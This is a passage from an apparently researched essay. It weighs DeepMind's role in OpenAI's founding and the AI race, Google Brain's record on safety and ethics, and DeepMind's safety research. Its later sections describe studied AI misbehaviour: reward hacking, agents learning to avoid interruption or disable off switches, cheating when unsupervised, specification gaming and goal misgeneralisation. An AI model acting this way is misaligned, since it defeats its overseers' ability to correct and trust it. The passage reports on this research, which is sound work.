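In his private emails, Musk worried more about DeepMind than about Page. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab Freemind, to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*.

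Mallaby's explanation is less flattering to Musk. In passages quoted in *Book review* on LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind had turned down his bid, and that he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Musk cited Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence that Hassabis was one.

Google's purchase could explain Musk's bitterness over the bid, though a sale to Facebook would have left him just as bitter. It explains less of his fear of Hassabis, who would have been just as ambitious running an independent company.

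Mallaby also reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and Reid Hoffman had attended DeepMind's safety board meeting at SpaceX and then used what they heard there. The meeting took place in August 2015, but the emails show that Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for a rival lab in June. The meeting therefore didn't give him the idea, though he may have learned something useful there.

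### Altman without Musk

Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, proposed a new lab. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

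Altman sent a fuller plan in June. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare Y Combinator building, and five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

Altman's email mentioned Google but not DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind by then, so the name covered both, and the email doesn't prove that he would have sent it if another company had owned DeepMind. But evidence from the trial suggests that his worry extended beyond Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he and Musk wanted to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Altman could have sent the same email about Facebook.

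The sale may have discouraged Altman from starting OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he almost didn't start it because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead. DeepMind contributed to that lead. A weaker Google would have given him less reason to compete but a better chance of succeeding.

It is less certain that Altman could have managed without Musk. He and Brockman, a software engineer who became OpenAI's president, first planned to raise $100m. Musk told them to announce $1bn so that they wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In early 2016 he agreed to give $20m a year for three years, which was 57% of the budget, with Altman giving $10m a year and others $5m. He gave much less than he had promised. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised under $45m from him and over $90m from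 everyone else. His money therefore mattered most at the beginning, when a new lab could most easily have failed.

Recruiting was at least as important as money, and Sutskever was the scientist the founders most wanted. He testified that he gave up a $6m-a-year salary at Google to join OpenAI. Musk claims a central role in persuading him, but Local News Matters reports that Brockman told the jury he got Sutskever's final yes himself, in a last-minute text message. Sutskever worked at Google Brain, so the founders would have had to recruit him from Google no matter who owned DeepMind.

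Readers of *OpenAI Email Archives* disagree about how much OpenAI's founding depended on Musk's fear of Page. One thinks OpenAI would not have launched without Musk's support, which he gave because he didn't want Page to control AGI. Another thinks Musk's quarrel with Page was "interchangeable" with complaints he would have found about anyone ahead of him, because people like him tend to believe they can do the most important job better than others.

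Musk's later behaviour supports the view that he would have found some other reason to start an AI lab if Google hadn't bought DeepMind. In 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI, and by then he was worried that Microsoft would control AGI through its deal with OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury AI would be safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it, then conceded that xAI is a for-profit company.

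### Google Brain alone, or DeepMind alone

If Google had not bought DeepMind, Google Brain would still have frightened people. Musk testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", but the money and the computers did not come from DeepMind. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that most labs use to train neural networks. Facebook's AI group had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo.

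However, people at OpenAI also judged competitors by their results, and many of the most striking results came from DeepMind. In January 2018 Brockman counted only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years: OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go. Google Brain alone would probably have worried Altman almost as much as Brain and DeepMind together, but it would have alarmed Musk less, because he wrote about DeepMind constantly.

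An independent DeepMind would have competed with OpenAI for donors and staff, and it would have had a claim to the moral high ground that Google's money couldn't buy. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and he wanted to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to compete. An hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman later called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

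That argument works much better against a subsidiary of Google than against an independent lab with its own safety board. Some of OpenAI's early staff might have joined such a lab. Hoffman, who gave money to OpenAI and later pledged $1bn to help DeepMind leave Google, might instead have funded DeepMind from the start. The best reason to think the sale mattered is that it allowed OpenAI to present itself as the only serious lab working for the public.

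But an independent DeepMind would not have reassured everyone. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Hassabis himself might create one. Their email is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they wrote it almost two years after the founding, mainly to stop Musk from taking absolute control of OpenAI, and had good reason to begin with a fear they knew he held. If they were sincere, though, a DeepMind that answered only to Hassabis might have frightened them more than one that answered to Google.

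### From OpenAI to the race

OpenAI nearly became irrelevant long before ChatGPT. In January 2018 Musk wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left its board the next month. In December he put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year.

Fear of Google and DeepMind helped push OpenAI into its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, about four years after OpenAI's founders set out to keep AI out of the hands of such companies. In October 2020 Altman defended the partnership in a text message to Musk, saying that there was no way to "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had been following DeepMind's progress and that Google had been the leader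 in machine learning.

The timing of ChatGPT's release was also partly due to chance. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had been senior staff at OpenAI, had left and started their company in 2021. The race therefore resulted partly from a quarrel among OpenAI's staff that had little to do with DeepMind.

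Without OpenAI, somebody else might have set off the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that Altman and Musk started it for reasons unrelated to competition with China, and that nuclear treaties show even hostile countries can cooperate. It is plausible that the race would have started several years later than 2022, but much less plausible that it would never have started. Google had published the transformer, and any well-funded company could afford to train a model like GPT-3. Someone would very likely have released a popular chatbot by the late 2020s, and Google would have had to respond to it as it did to ChatGPT.

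### Multiplying the links

The events in this story all happened, but it is uncertain whether each one depended on the one before it. The sale caused the race only if Musk would not have backed a new lab without the sale, nobody would have built a comparable lab without Musk, and the race would have started much later without such a lab.

The table estimates Musk's part from the earlier rough guesses about who would have owned DeepMind if Google's bid had failed, plus guesses about how Musk would have reacted.

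| If Google's bid had failed | Chance of this outcome | Chance that Musk would then not have backed a new lab | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook buys DeepMind | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepMind stays independent | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Rivals hire away its best people | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Musk buys DeepMind | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | | 40.5% |

The figure for Facebook is low because Zuckerberg thought Musk's fears about AI were "hysterical", so Musk would hardly have been happier with Zuckerberg in charge than with Page.

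Suppose next that, without Musk, there was a 50% chance that nobody would have built a comparable lab. The chance that OpenAI owed its existence to the sale is then

0.405 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

If, without such a lab, there was a 50% chance that the race would have started at least two years later, the chance that the sale brought the race forward by that much is

0.405 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

A critic who is much surer of the story might put the three chances at 70%, 80% and 80%. Each step then looks likely, but the chance of all three is only 45%. A sceptic who puts them at 20%, 30% and 30% gets about 2%. The estimates also tend to be wrong in the same direction. Someone who overrates the influence of individuals in history will probably set all three too high, and multiplying them compounds the errors.

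If DeepMind had never existed, Musk might not have worried about AI in time to back a lab, because it was Hassabis who convinced him that AI might be dangerous. He could still have got the idea elsewhere, since both he and Altman read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the chance that Musk would not have backed a lab rises to 60% in this world and the other figures stay the same, the chance that DeepMind's existence brought the race forward by two years is 15%. Hassabis's conversations with Musk may therefore have contributed more to OpenAI's founding than the sale to Google did.

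### Cause and blame

Even if OpenAI would not have existed without the sale, Hassabis would not bear the same responsibility for its conduct as for his own. Musk and Altman were well informed and had other options. Altman had been planning a public letter calling for AI regulation, but in June 2015 he proposed delaying it until the lab was under way. English and American courts often hold that another person's free and deliberate act breaks the causal link between someone's conduct and a later harm. People judge moral responsibility in much the same way, especially when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

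Hassabis could have foreseen a little of what followed the sale. Musk had told him that Page should not control the future of AI, and Musk had the money to act on that view. But nobody in January 2014 could reasonably have predicted a nonprofit that would turn to Microsoft for money and release the world's most popular chatbot.

Hassabis also objected once OpenAI existed. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and was "actually very dangerous". In response, Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, and that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup". Hassabis's warning counts in his favour, but DeepMind's counteroffers are harder to judge because Google had a commercial interest in stopping a competitor.

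Anyone who excuses Hassabis on the grounds that OpenAI's faults belong to the people who ran it must also credit those people with its achievements. DeepMind then can't claim moral credit for whatever good came of having a rival.

### Whether OpenAI was good for safety

The sale's effect on OpenAI counts against DeepMind only if the world would have been safer without OpenAI. The main argument that it would have been safer is that DeepMind would have had more time without a rival. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk that the first company to develop AGI would gain an enormous advantage, and that stakes this high could make safety a secondary concern. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, but he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* thinks DeepMind had no real competitor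 before OpenAI, so its leaders could have slowed down near the end.

OpenAI began with promises much like DeepMind's and didn't keep them much better. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. In 2018 Brockman wrote that the founders were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Less than five years later, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumour about a competitor.

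The case in OpenAI's favour is that a world with only Google might have been worse. If Musk's account of Page is even roughly accurate, one of the two men who controlled Google didn't much mind whether humanity survived. Hassabis cared a great deal, but the oversight he wanted had failed. With a single leading lab, outsiders would have had little to compare it with, and worried researchers would have had few other places to go. ChatGPT also showed the public and governments what AI could do while it was still fairly weak, which may have given them more time to prepare than if Google had kept its progress private.

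OpenAI did become the counterweight that Musk had given up on. By August 2026 Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios. Anthropic complicates the accounts further. Its founders left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety, and it has since published a lot of safety research and refused terms that the Pentagon wanted. But it is also another company in the race, which the rumour about its plans helped to start.

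On balance, OpenAI was probably somewhat bad for safety. The lost time is fairly certain, while the danger of a world led by Google alone is a guess about people who never had the chance to misuse that position. A 60% chance that OpenAI made the world less safe seems reasonable, with a 40% chance that it made the world safer. If the harm would be worth −10 points and the benefit +10, its expected value is

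0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2

If there is a 20% chance that the sale led to OpenAI's creation, the sale's share of this is −0.4. A critic who is certain that the sale created OpenAI and that OpenAI did harm would count the full −10 against DeepMind. Someone who thinks OpenAI was more likely to have helped would have to count the sale slightly in DeepMind's favour.

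## Google Brain's safety and ethics record as a comparison

Google Brain shared an owner with DeepMind for nine years, but it had neither DeepMind's founders nor the conditions they set. That makes it the best available *internal comparator*, a group in the same company whose conduct gives some indication of what Google would have done without DeepMind. Brain was part of Google Research, which Jeff Dean led from 2018, and managers and lawyers outside Brain made many of the decisions about its papers.

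### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Google Brain researchers led one of the most influential early papers on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways in which a badly designed system could cause an accident, meaning unintended harm, and used an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI.

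| Problem | Why accidents happen | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Its goal leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Its goal has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check its work often enough | Throw away a phone that somebody wanted |
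| Safe exploration | It learns by trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | It works in a different place from the one where it learned | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested remedies and experiments for each problem. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But that robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better baseline for the penalty is how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even this can go wrong, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

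*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately avoids stories about superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they lead to needless speculation. Olah (2016) took the same position in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. The paper's acknowledgements thank the Brain team for encouraging its publication. So in 2016 Google was willing to publish safety research under its name, at least when the research treated safety as an engineering problem and the dangerous product was hypothetical.

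Other researchers at Google were studying how neural networks fail. In December 2013, a month before Google bought DeepMind, Christian Szegedy of Google and several co-authors reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify a picture. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, published a simple recipe for making them:

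x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture, J is the network's error and ε is a tiny number. The formula makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever would increase the error. In the paper's best-known example, a network classified the original picture as a panda with 58% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Olah worked on finding out what individual parts of a network detect. He and his colleagues started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until one part of the network responded as strongly as possible. If the resulting image was full of dogs' faces, that part probably detected dogs. Safety researchers now hope to use methods developed from this one to check what a powerful model is really doing. Google would almost certainly have had both lines of research without DeepMind, since they grew out of ordinary curiosity about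 image recognition.

### Fairness research and model cards

Google's managers were more nervous about research on discrimination. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, an investigation for *Wired*, Simonite (2021) reports that they held up the company's first paper on fairness for months while they debated whether Google should discuss the subject in public. The paper, published in 2016, proposed that a lender should approve the same proportion of reliable borrowers in every group. A program that approves 80% of reliable borrowers in one group but only 60% in another fails this test, however accurate it is overall.

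Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft a few weeks later. She chose to study smile detection partly because people like smiles, but still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about race and gender. In 2017 she formed a team within Brain called Ethical AI. According to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, team member Alex Hanna said the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google was "feeling particularly magnanimous". Timnit Gebru became the team's co-leader in September 2018. She was known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with Black women than with white men.

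The team had only about a dozen people, but it changed several Google products. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced model cards, short documents that describe where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also got Gmail to stop suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man. It helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media companies that Google had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs much more freely. The limit cost Google potential revenue, and none of DeepMind's oversight bodies is known to have won a similar concession.

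Success often depended on individual effort. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself because Google hadn't assigned engineers to do it.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the company's teams for responsible AI attended, but Gebru's team was not invited. That month Gebru began writing a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats words without understanding them.

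Bender gave a draft of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to MIT Technology Review, which described it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft warned that training large models used a lot of energy and money, and that the training text was too vast for anyone to check for abuse and bias. It also argued that the models drew effort away from research that might lead to real understanding, and that they could produce convincing misinformation. The draft had 128 references but no new experiments, and Mitchell expected people to find it boring.

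In November Megan Kacholia, an executive at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and several teammates' names from it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the emails in which Gebru and Dean gave their versions of the dispute. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said it ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru then threatened to leave unless Google revealed whom it had consulted, and that Google accepted her resignation.

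Gebru wrote that she had asked more than 30 researchers for comments and had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it. Google would not give her the criticisms in writing, so her manager, Samy Bengio, read them aloud to her. By Simonite's account, she offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise leave once her team was stable. She also emailed a mailing list for women at Brain, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. On 2 December Kacholia ended her employment immediately, citing that email, and Gebru says this was a firing.

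Dean had a point about the energy figures. The draft drew on a 2019 study that put the emissions from one unusually compute-intensive way of designing and training a model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Dean and colleagues calculated that this was 88 times too high. But such errors are usually corrected in revision. Google employees said that Bengio had approved the paper and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper. Dean's objections may have been sincere, but they don't explain why Google's managers refused to allow a revision.

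Mitchell then wrote a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to its statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). These accounts are compatible, since she could have broken security rules while collecting evidence of a real problem.

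Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Within a week of her departure, it had more than 4,500 signatories including people outside Google, some of them from DeepMind, according to Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020). Bengio left for Apple. Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI, and Dean admitted that the company's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics.

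### Lawyers as editors

Google began tightening its control over papers before Gebru left. Three employees told Reuters that a review of "sensitive topics" started in June 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including face analysis and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

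One of these papers was about systems that recommend videos and other content. The draft raised concerns that they could promote disinformation and political polarisation. A manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version says instead that such systems can promote accurate information and diversity of content.

Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had removed the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had only corrected inaccurately used legal terms. That might explain why "breach" was removed, but it hardly explains the change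 from "dangers" to "risks".

Google did publish Carlini's paper, so the main result reached the public. Dean also conceded that the review process "is and was confusing" and asked a senior colleague, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Still, Amodei and colleagues had listed this kind of security research as related to their own field. Google had encouraged its staff to write about a hypothetical robot, but was much less comfortable when they found faults in a technology its search engine already used.

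### Brain and DeepMind side by side

DeepMind had a clear lead in staff working on long-term safety. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) estimated that 20 to 25 of DeepMind's more than 1,000 employees worked on its two alignment teams. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend.) Google Brain has no entry in the overview's table, though the table includes a project that had occupied roughly one person for a summer. Thomas and Eli call the overview their best guess and may have missed individuals at Brain, but they would probably have noticed a team.

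| | DeepMind | Google Brain and Google Research |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety staff | 20 to 25 in 2022, according to Thomas and Eli | No count, and no team in Thomas and Eli's overview |
| Publications | No comparable count | More than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, according to Dean in 2020 |
| Dissent | No comparable dismissal has come to light | Gebru and Mitchell left after the dispute over the paper |
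| Outside oversight | A board that met once and a health panel that published two reports | None of Brain's own, and a company-wide council that lasted just over a week |

Dean's figure of 200 papers was out of more than 1,000 research projects. It shows that Google was interested in "responsible AI", but that term covers everything from privacy to bias, and few of the papers can have been about losing control of powerful machines.

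The closest thing to a direct test of how the two labs handled dissent came in December 2021, when Iason Gabriel's team at DeepMind published its warnings about language models. Many of them were also in Gebru's paper, and nobody seems to have lost a job over them. But by then Google had learned how damaging a public fight with its researchers could be. DeepMind was also far from Google's main products, while Brain's language models were already part of search. A Google employee told Simonite that resistance to critical research grew as it got closer to search and advertising. DeepMind's researchers may have had more freedom mainly because their work threatened less revenue, so the comparison probably overstates DeepMind's tolerance of dissent.

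Neither group had strong outside oversight, though DeepMind tried to get it. After Google disbanded its 2019 ethics council, Meredith Whittaker wrote that the company had told her to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, according to AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*. Whittaker led Google's Open Research project and had helped organise an employee walkout. Google denied retaliating against the walkout's organisers.

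Internal oversight didn't help Gebru either. She had mentioned her paper to Croak, who sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, which later took over supervising DeepMind. Croak was interested and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

### How far to trust the comparison

Google Brain's record understates what Google would have done about safety without DeepMind. Google owned both groups, so its executives could leave long-term safety to Shane Legg's researchers in London. Otherwise, Google might have started a similar team at Brain. Comparing DeepMind with Brain therefore gives DeepMind too much credit.

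*Contamination*, DeepMind's influence on the group used to judge it, biases the comparison in the opposite direction. *Concrete Problems* is the clearest case. It thanks Legg and his colleague Laurent Orseau for detailed feedback, and credits DeepMind's Greg Wayne with one idea for preventing side effects. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* notes that the paper appeared barely two weeks after DeepMind announced research with Oxford on a "kill switch" for AI. If Brain's researchers took safety more seriously because of DeepMind, Google without DeepMind would have done worse than Brain did, and the comparison gives DeepMind too little credit.

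This influence was probably modest. Two weeks is too short to write such a paper, and its authors said that parts of it were inspired by earlier informal writing by two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, who worked for neither Google nor DeepMind. Google seems to have moved first on fairness. It sponsored the field's main workshop in 2016, and in 2019 DeepMind began sponsoring the conference that grew out of that workshop. The work on adversarial examples began before Google owned DeepMind.

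DeepMind may also have drawn safety researchers who would otherwise have gone to Brain, because someone who worried about AGI in 2016 had an obvious reason to prefer a lab whose founders shared the worry. Geoffrey Irving worked at Brain, moved to OpenAI and then joined DeepMind, where he led research on getting AI systems to criticise each other's answers. This sorting makes Brain look less interested in safety than it would have been if DeepMind had never existed, which again makes DeepMind look better by comparison. Geography limited the effect, because many of DeepMind's European recruits might not have moved to California.

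Finally, Brain lost some of its best safety researchers to OpenAI. Amodei left within months of publishing *Concrete Problems*, and Olah followed in 2018. Both later helped found Anthropic. If OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind, Google would have lost them anyway, and the comparison is fair on this point. If not, Google might have kept them. Brain's thin record on long-term safety would then be partly a result of DeepMind's existence, and the comparison would again make DeepMind look better than it should.

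A rough calculation shows how much these flaws could matter. Suppose that DeepMind had 22 people working on long-term safety in 2022, and that six of them would have done similar work at Google if DeepMind had never existed. On the earlier guesses about Musk, there is a 30% chance that OpenAI would not have existed in that world. Google might then have kept five safety researchers whom it actually lost, which adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Suppose also that there was a 40% chance of Google starting its own team of ten, which adds another 4. Google without DeepMind would then have had

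6 + 1.5 + 4 = 11.5

of these researchers, leaving DeepMind with credit for 10.5 of its 22. The calculation leaves out anyone who was already working on safety at Brain, because nobody has counted them. It probably also counts some people twice, since a new team at Google would have tried to hire the same six researchers. DeepMind's share is therefore likely to be somewhat more than half, but well short of the whole team.

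## How much credit DeepMind's safety research earns

DeepMind probably gave Google about ten more long-term safety researchers than it would otherwise have had. The value of that increase depends on what DeepMind's researchers discovered and how soon somebody else would have discovered it.

### Off switches and small worlds

Much of DeepMind's early safety work concerned reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind its Atari agent. A program that learns this way tries to collect as much reward as it can, which may give it a reason to avoid its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns only 0.5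 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should temporarily take over the robot's choice of actions, so that the robot doesn't treat it as part of the task. Whether the robot still learns the wrong lesson depends on how it estimates future reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, it moves its estimate for an action towards

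r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is its new situation, Q is its estimate of what each possible next action a′ would earn, and γ is a discount for delay. The formula uses the best available action, so it doesn't matter if a person forces the robot to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions distort its estimates, though a simple modification fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a Q-learning robot will eventually act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof assumes that the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often and that its designer chose the right reward.

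Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* together. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) also describes Armstrong as a research associate of MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies AI risk. He had published another approach to the problem in 2015, so he would probably have continued this work without DeepMind.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this problem and seven others into simple computer games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The program receives one score, its reward, while the researchers judge it by a hidden second score that also reflects safety. In one game, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each step loses a point. The fastest route earns 45 points but pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route keeps the box movable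 and earns 43. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the fast route gets only 35. Other games test whether a program disables its off switch or cheats when its supervisor is away.

Two standard learning programs learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and his co-authors expected this, because neither program had a mechanism for handling such problems. They acknowledged that it might seem unfair to judge a program by a score it can't see, but argued that real designers will also leave things out of the rewards they write.

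### Learning from human preferences

If designers can't write down everything they want, a program could learn it from people instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), a joint project between DeepMind and OpenAI, was based on this idea. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. The conference version lists the remaining author, Tom Brown, under Google Brain.

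A person watches two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. The program practises the task with these scores as its reward, and the person compares new clips from its latest attempts.

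Learning from human comparisons took surprisingly little feedback. After 700 comparisons, simulated robots did almost as well as robots trained on the real reward. Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. Contractors took three to five seconds over each choice, so teaching a task took 30 minutes to five hours. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward, in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts the feedback for the backflips at 900 bits, one per comparison.

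When the researchers collected all their feedback at the start of training, a program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In another task, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping the object.

Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012, and described their main contribution as making that approach work for much more complex behaviour.

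A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a research programme based on this method. They assumed that programs can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. When a result is too complex for a person to judge, programs trained earlier in the same way could help. For instance, someone without time to read a long novel might judge it using one program that summarises the plot and another that looks for contradictions. With this help, the person could train a more capable program, which could then help to judge something harder. Leike and his colleagues warned that success was not guaranteed, and they left open whose preferences a program should follow.

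### Programs that miss the point

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected cases in which a program met its stated objective in a way its designer hadn't intended. She published the first list, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), on her personal blog. Two years later, in *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had about 60 examples, many of them from other people's lists. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. When *Specification gaming* was discussed on LessWrong, a co-author explained that they wanted to introduce the problem to machine-learning researchers, not to present new ideas.

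A program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared its simulated world with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert instead of looking for the order itself. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following, even though it could observe its reward falling further below zero. It still avoided obstacles skilfully.

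Shah and his co-authors distinguish expertly pursuing the wrong goal from ordinary incompetence. When they turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which did much less harm than pursuing the wrong goal. They found that Gopher, DeepMind's large language model, could also pursue the wrong goal. They showed it ten algebra problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" In another experiment, training on a wider range of situations solved the problem.

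Another group demonstrated goal misgeneralisation before DeepMind did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the demonstration to Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger, and describes DeepMind's examples as companions to it. But David Krueger worked on the 2018 research plan as an intern at DeepMind, so even this competing group had a link to the lab.

### Testing language models

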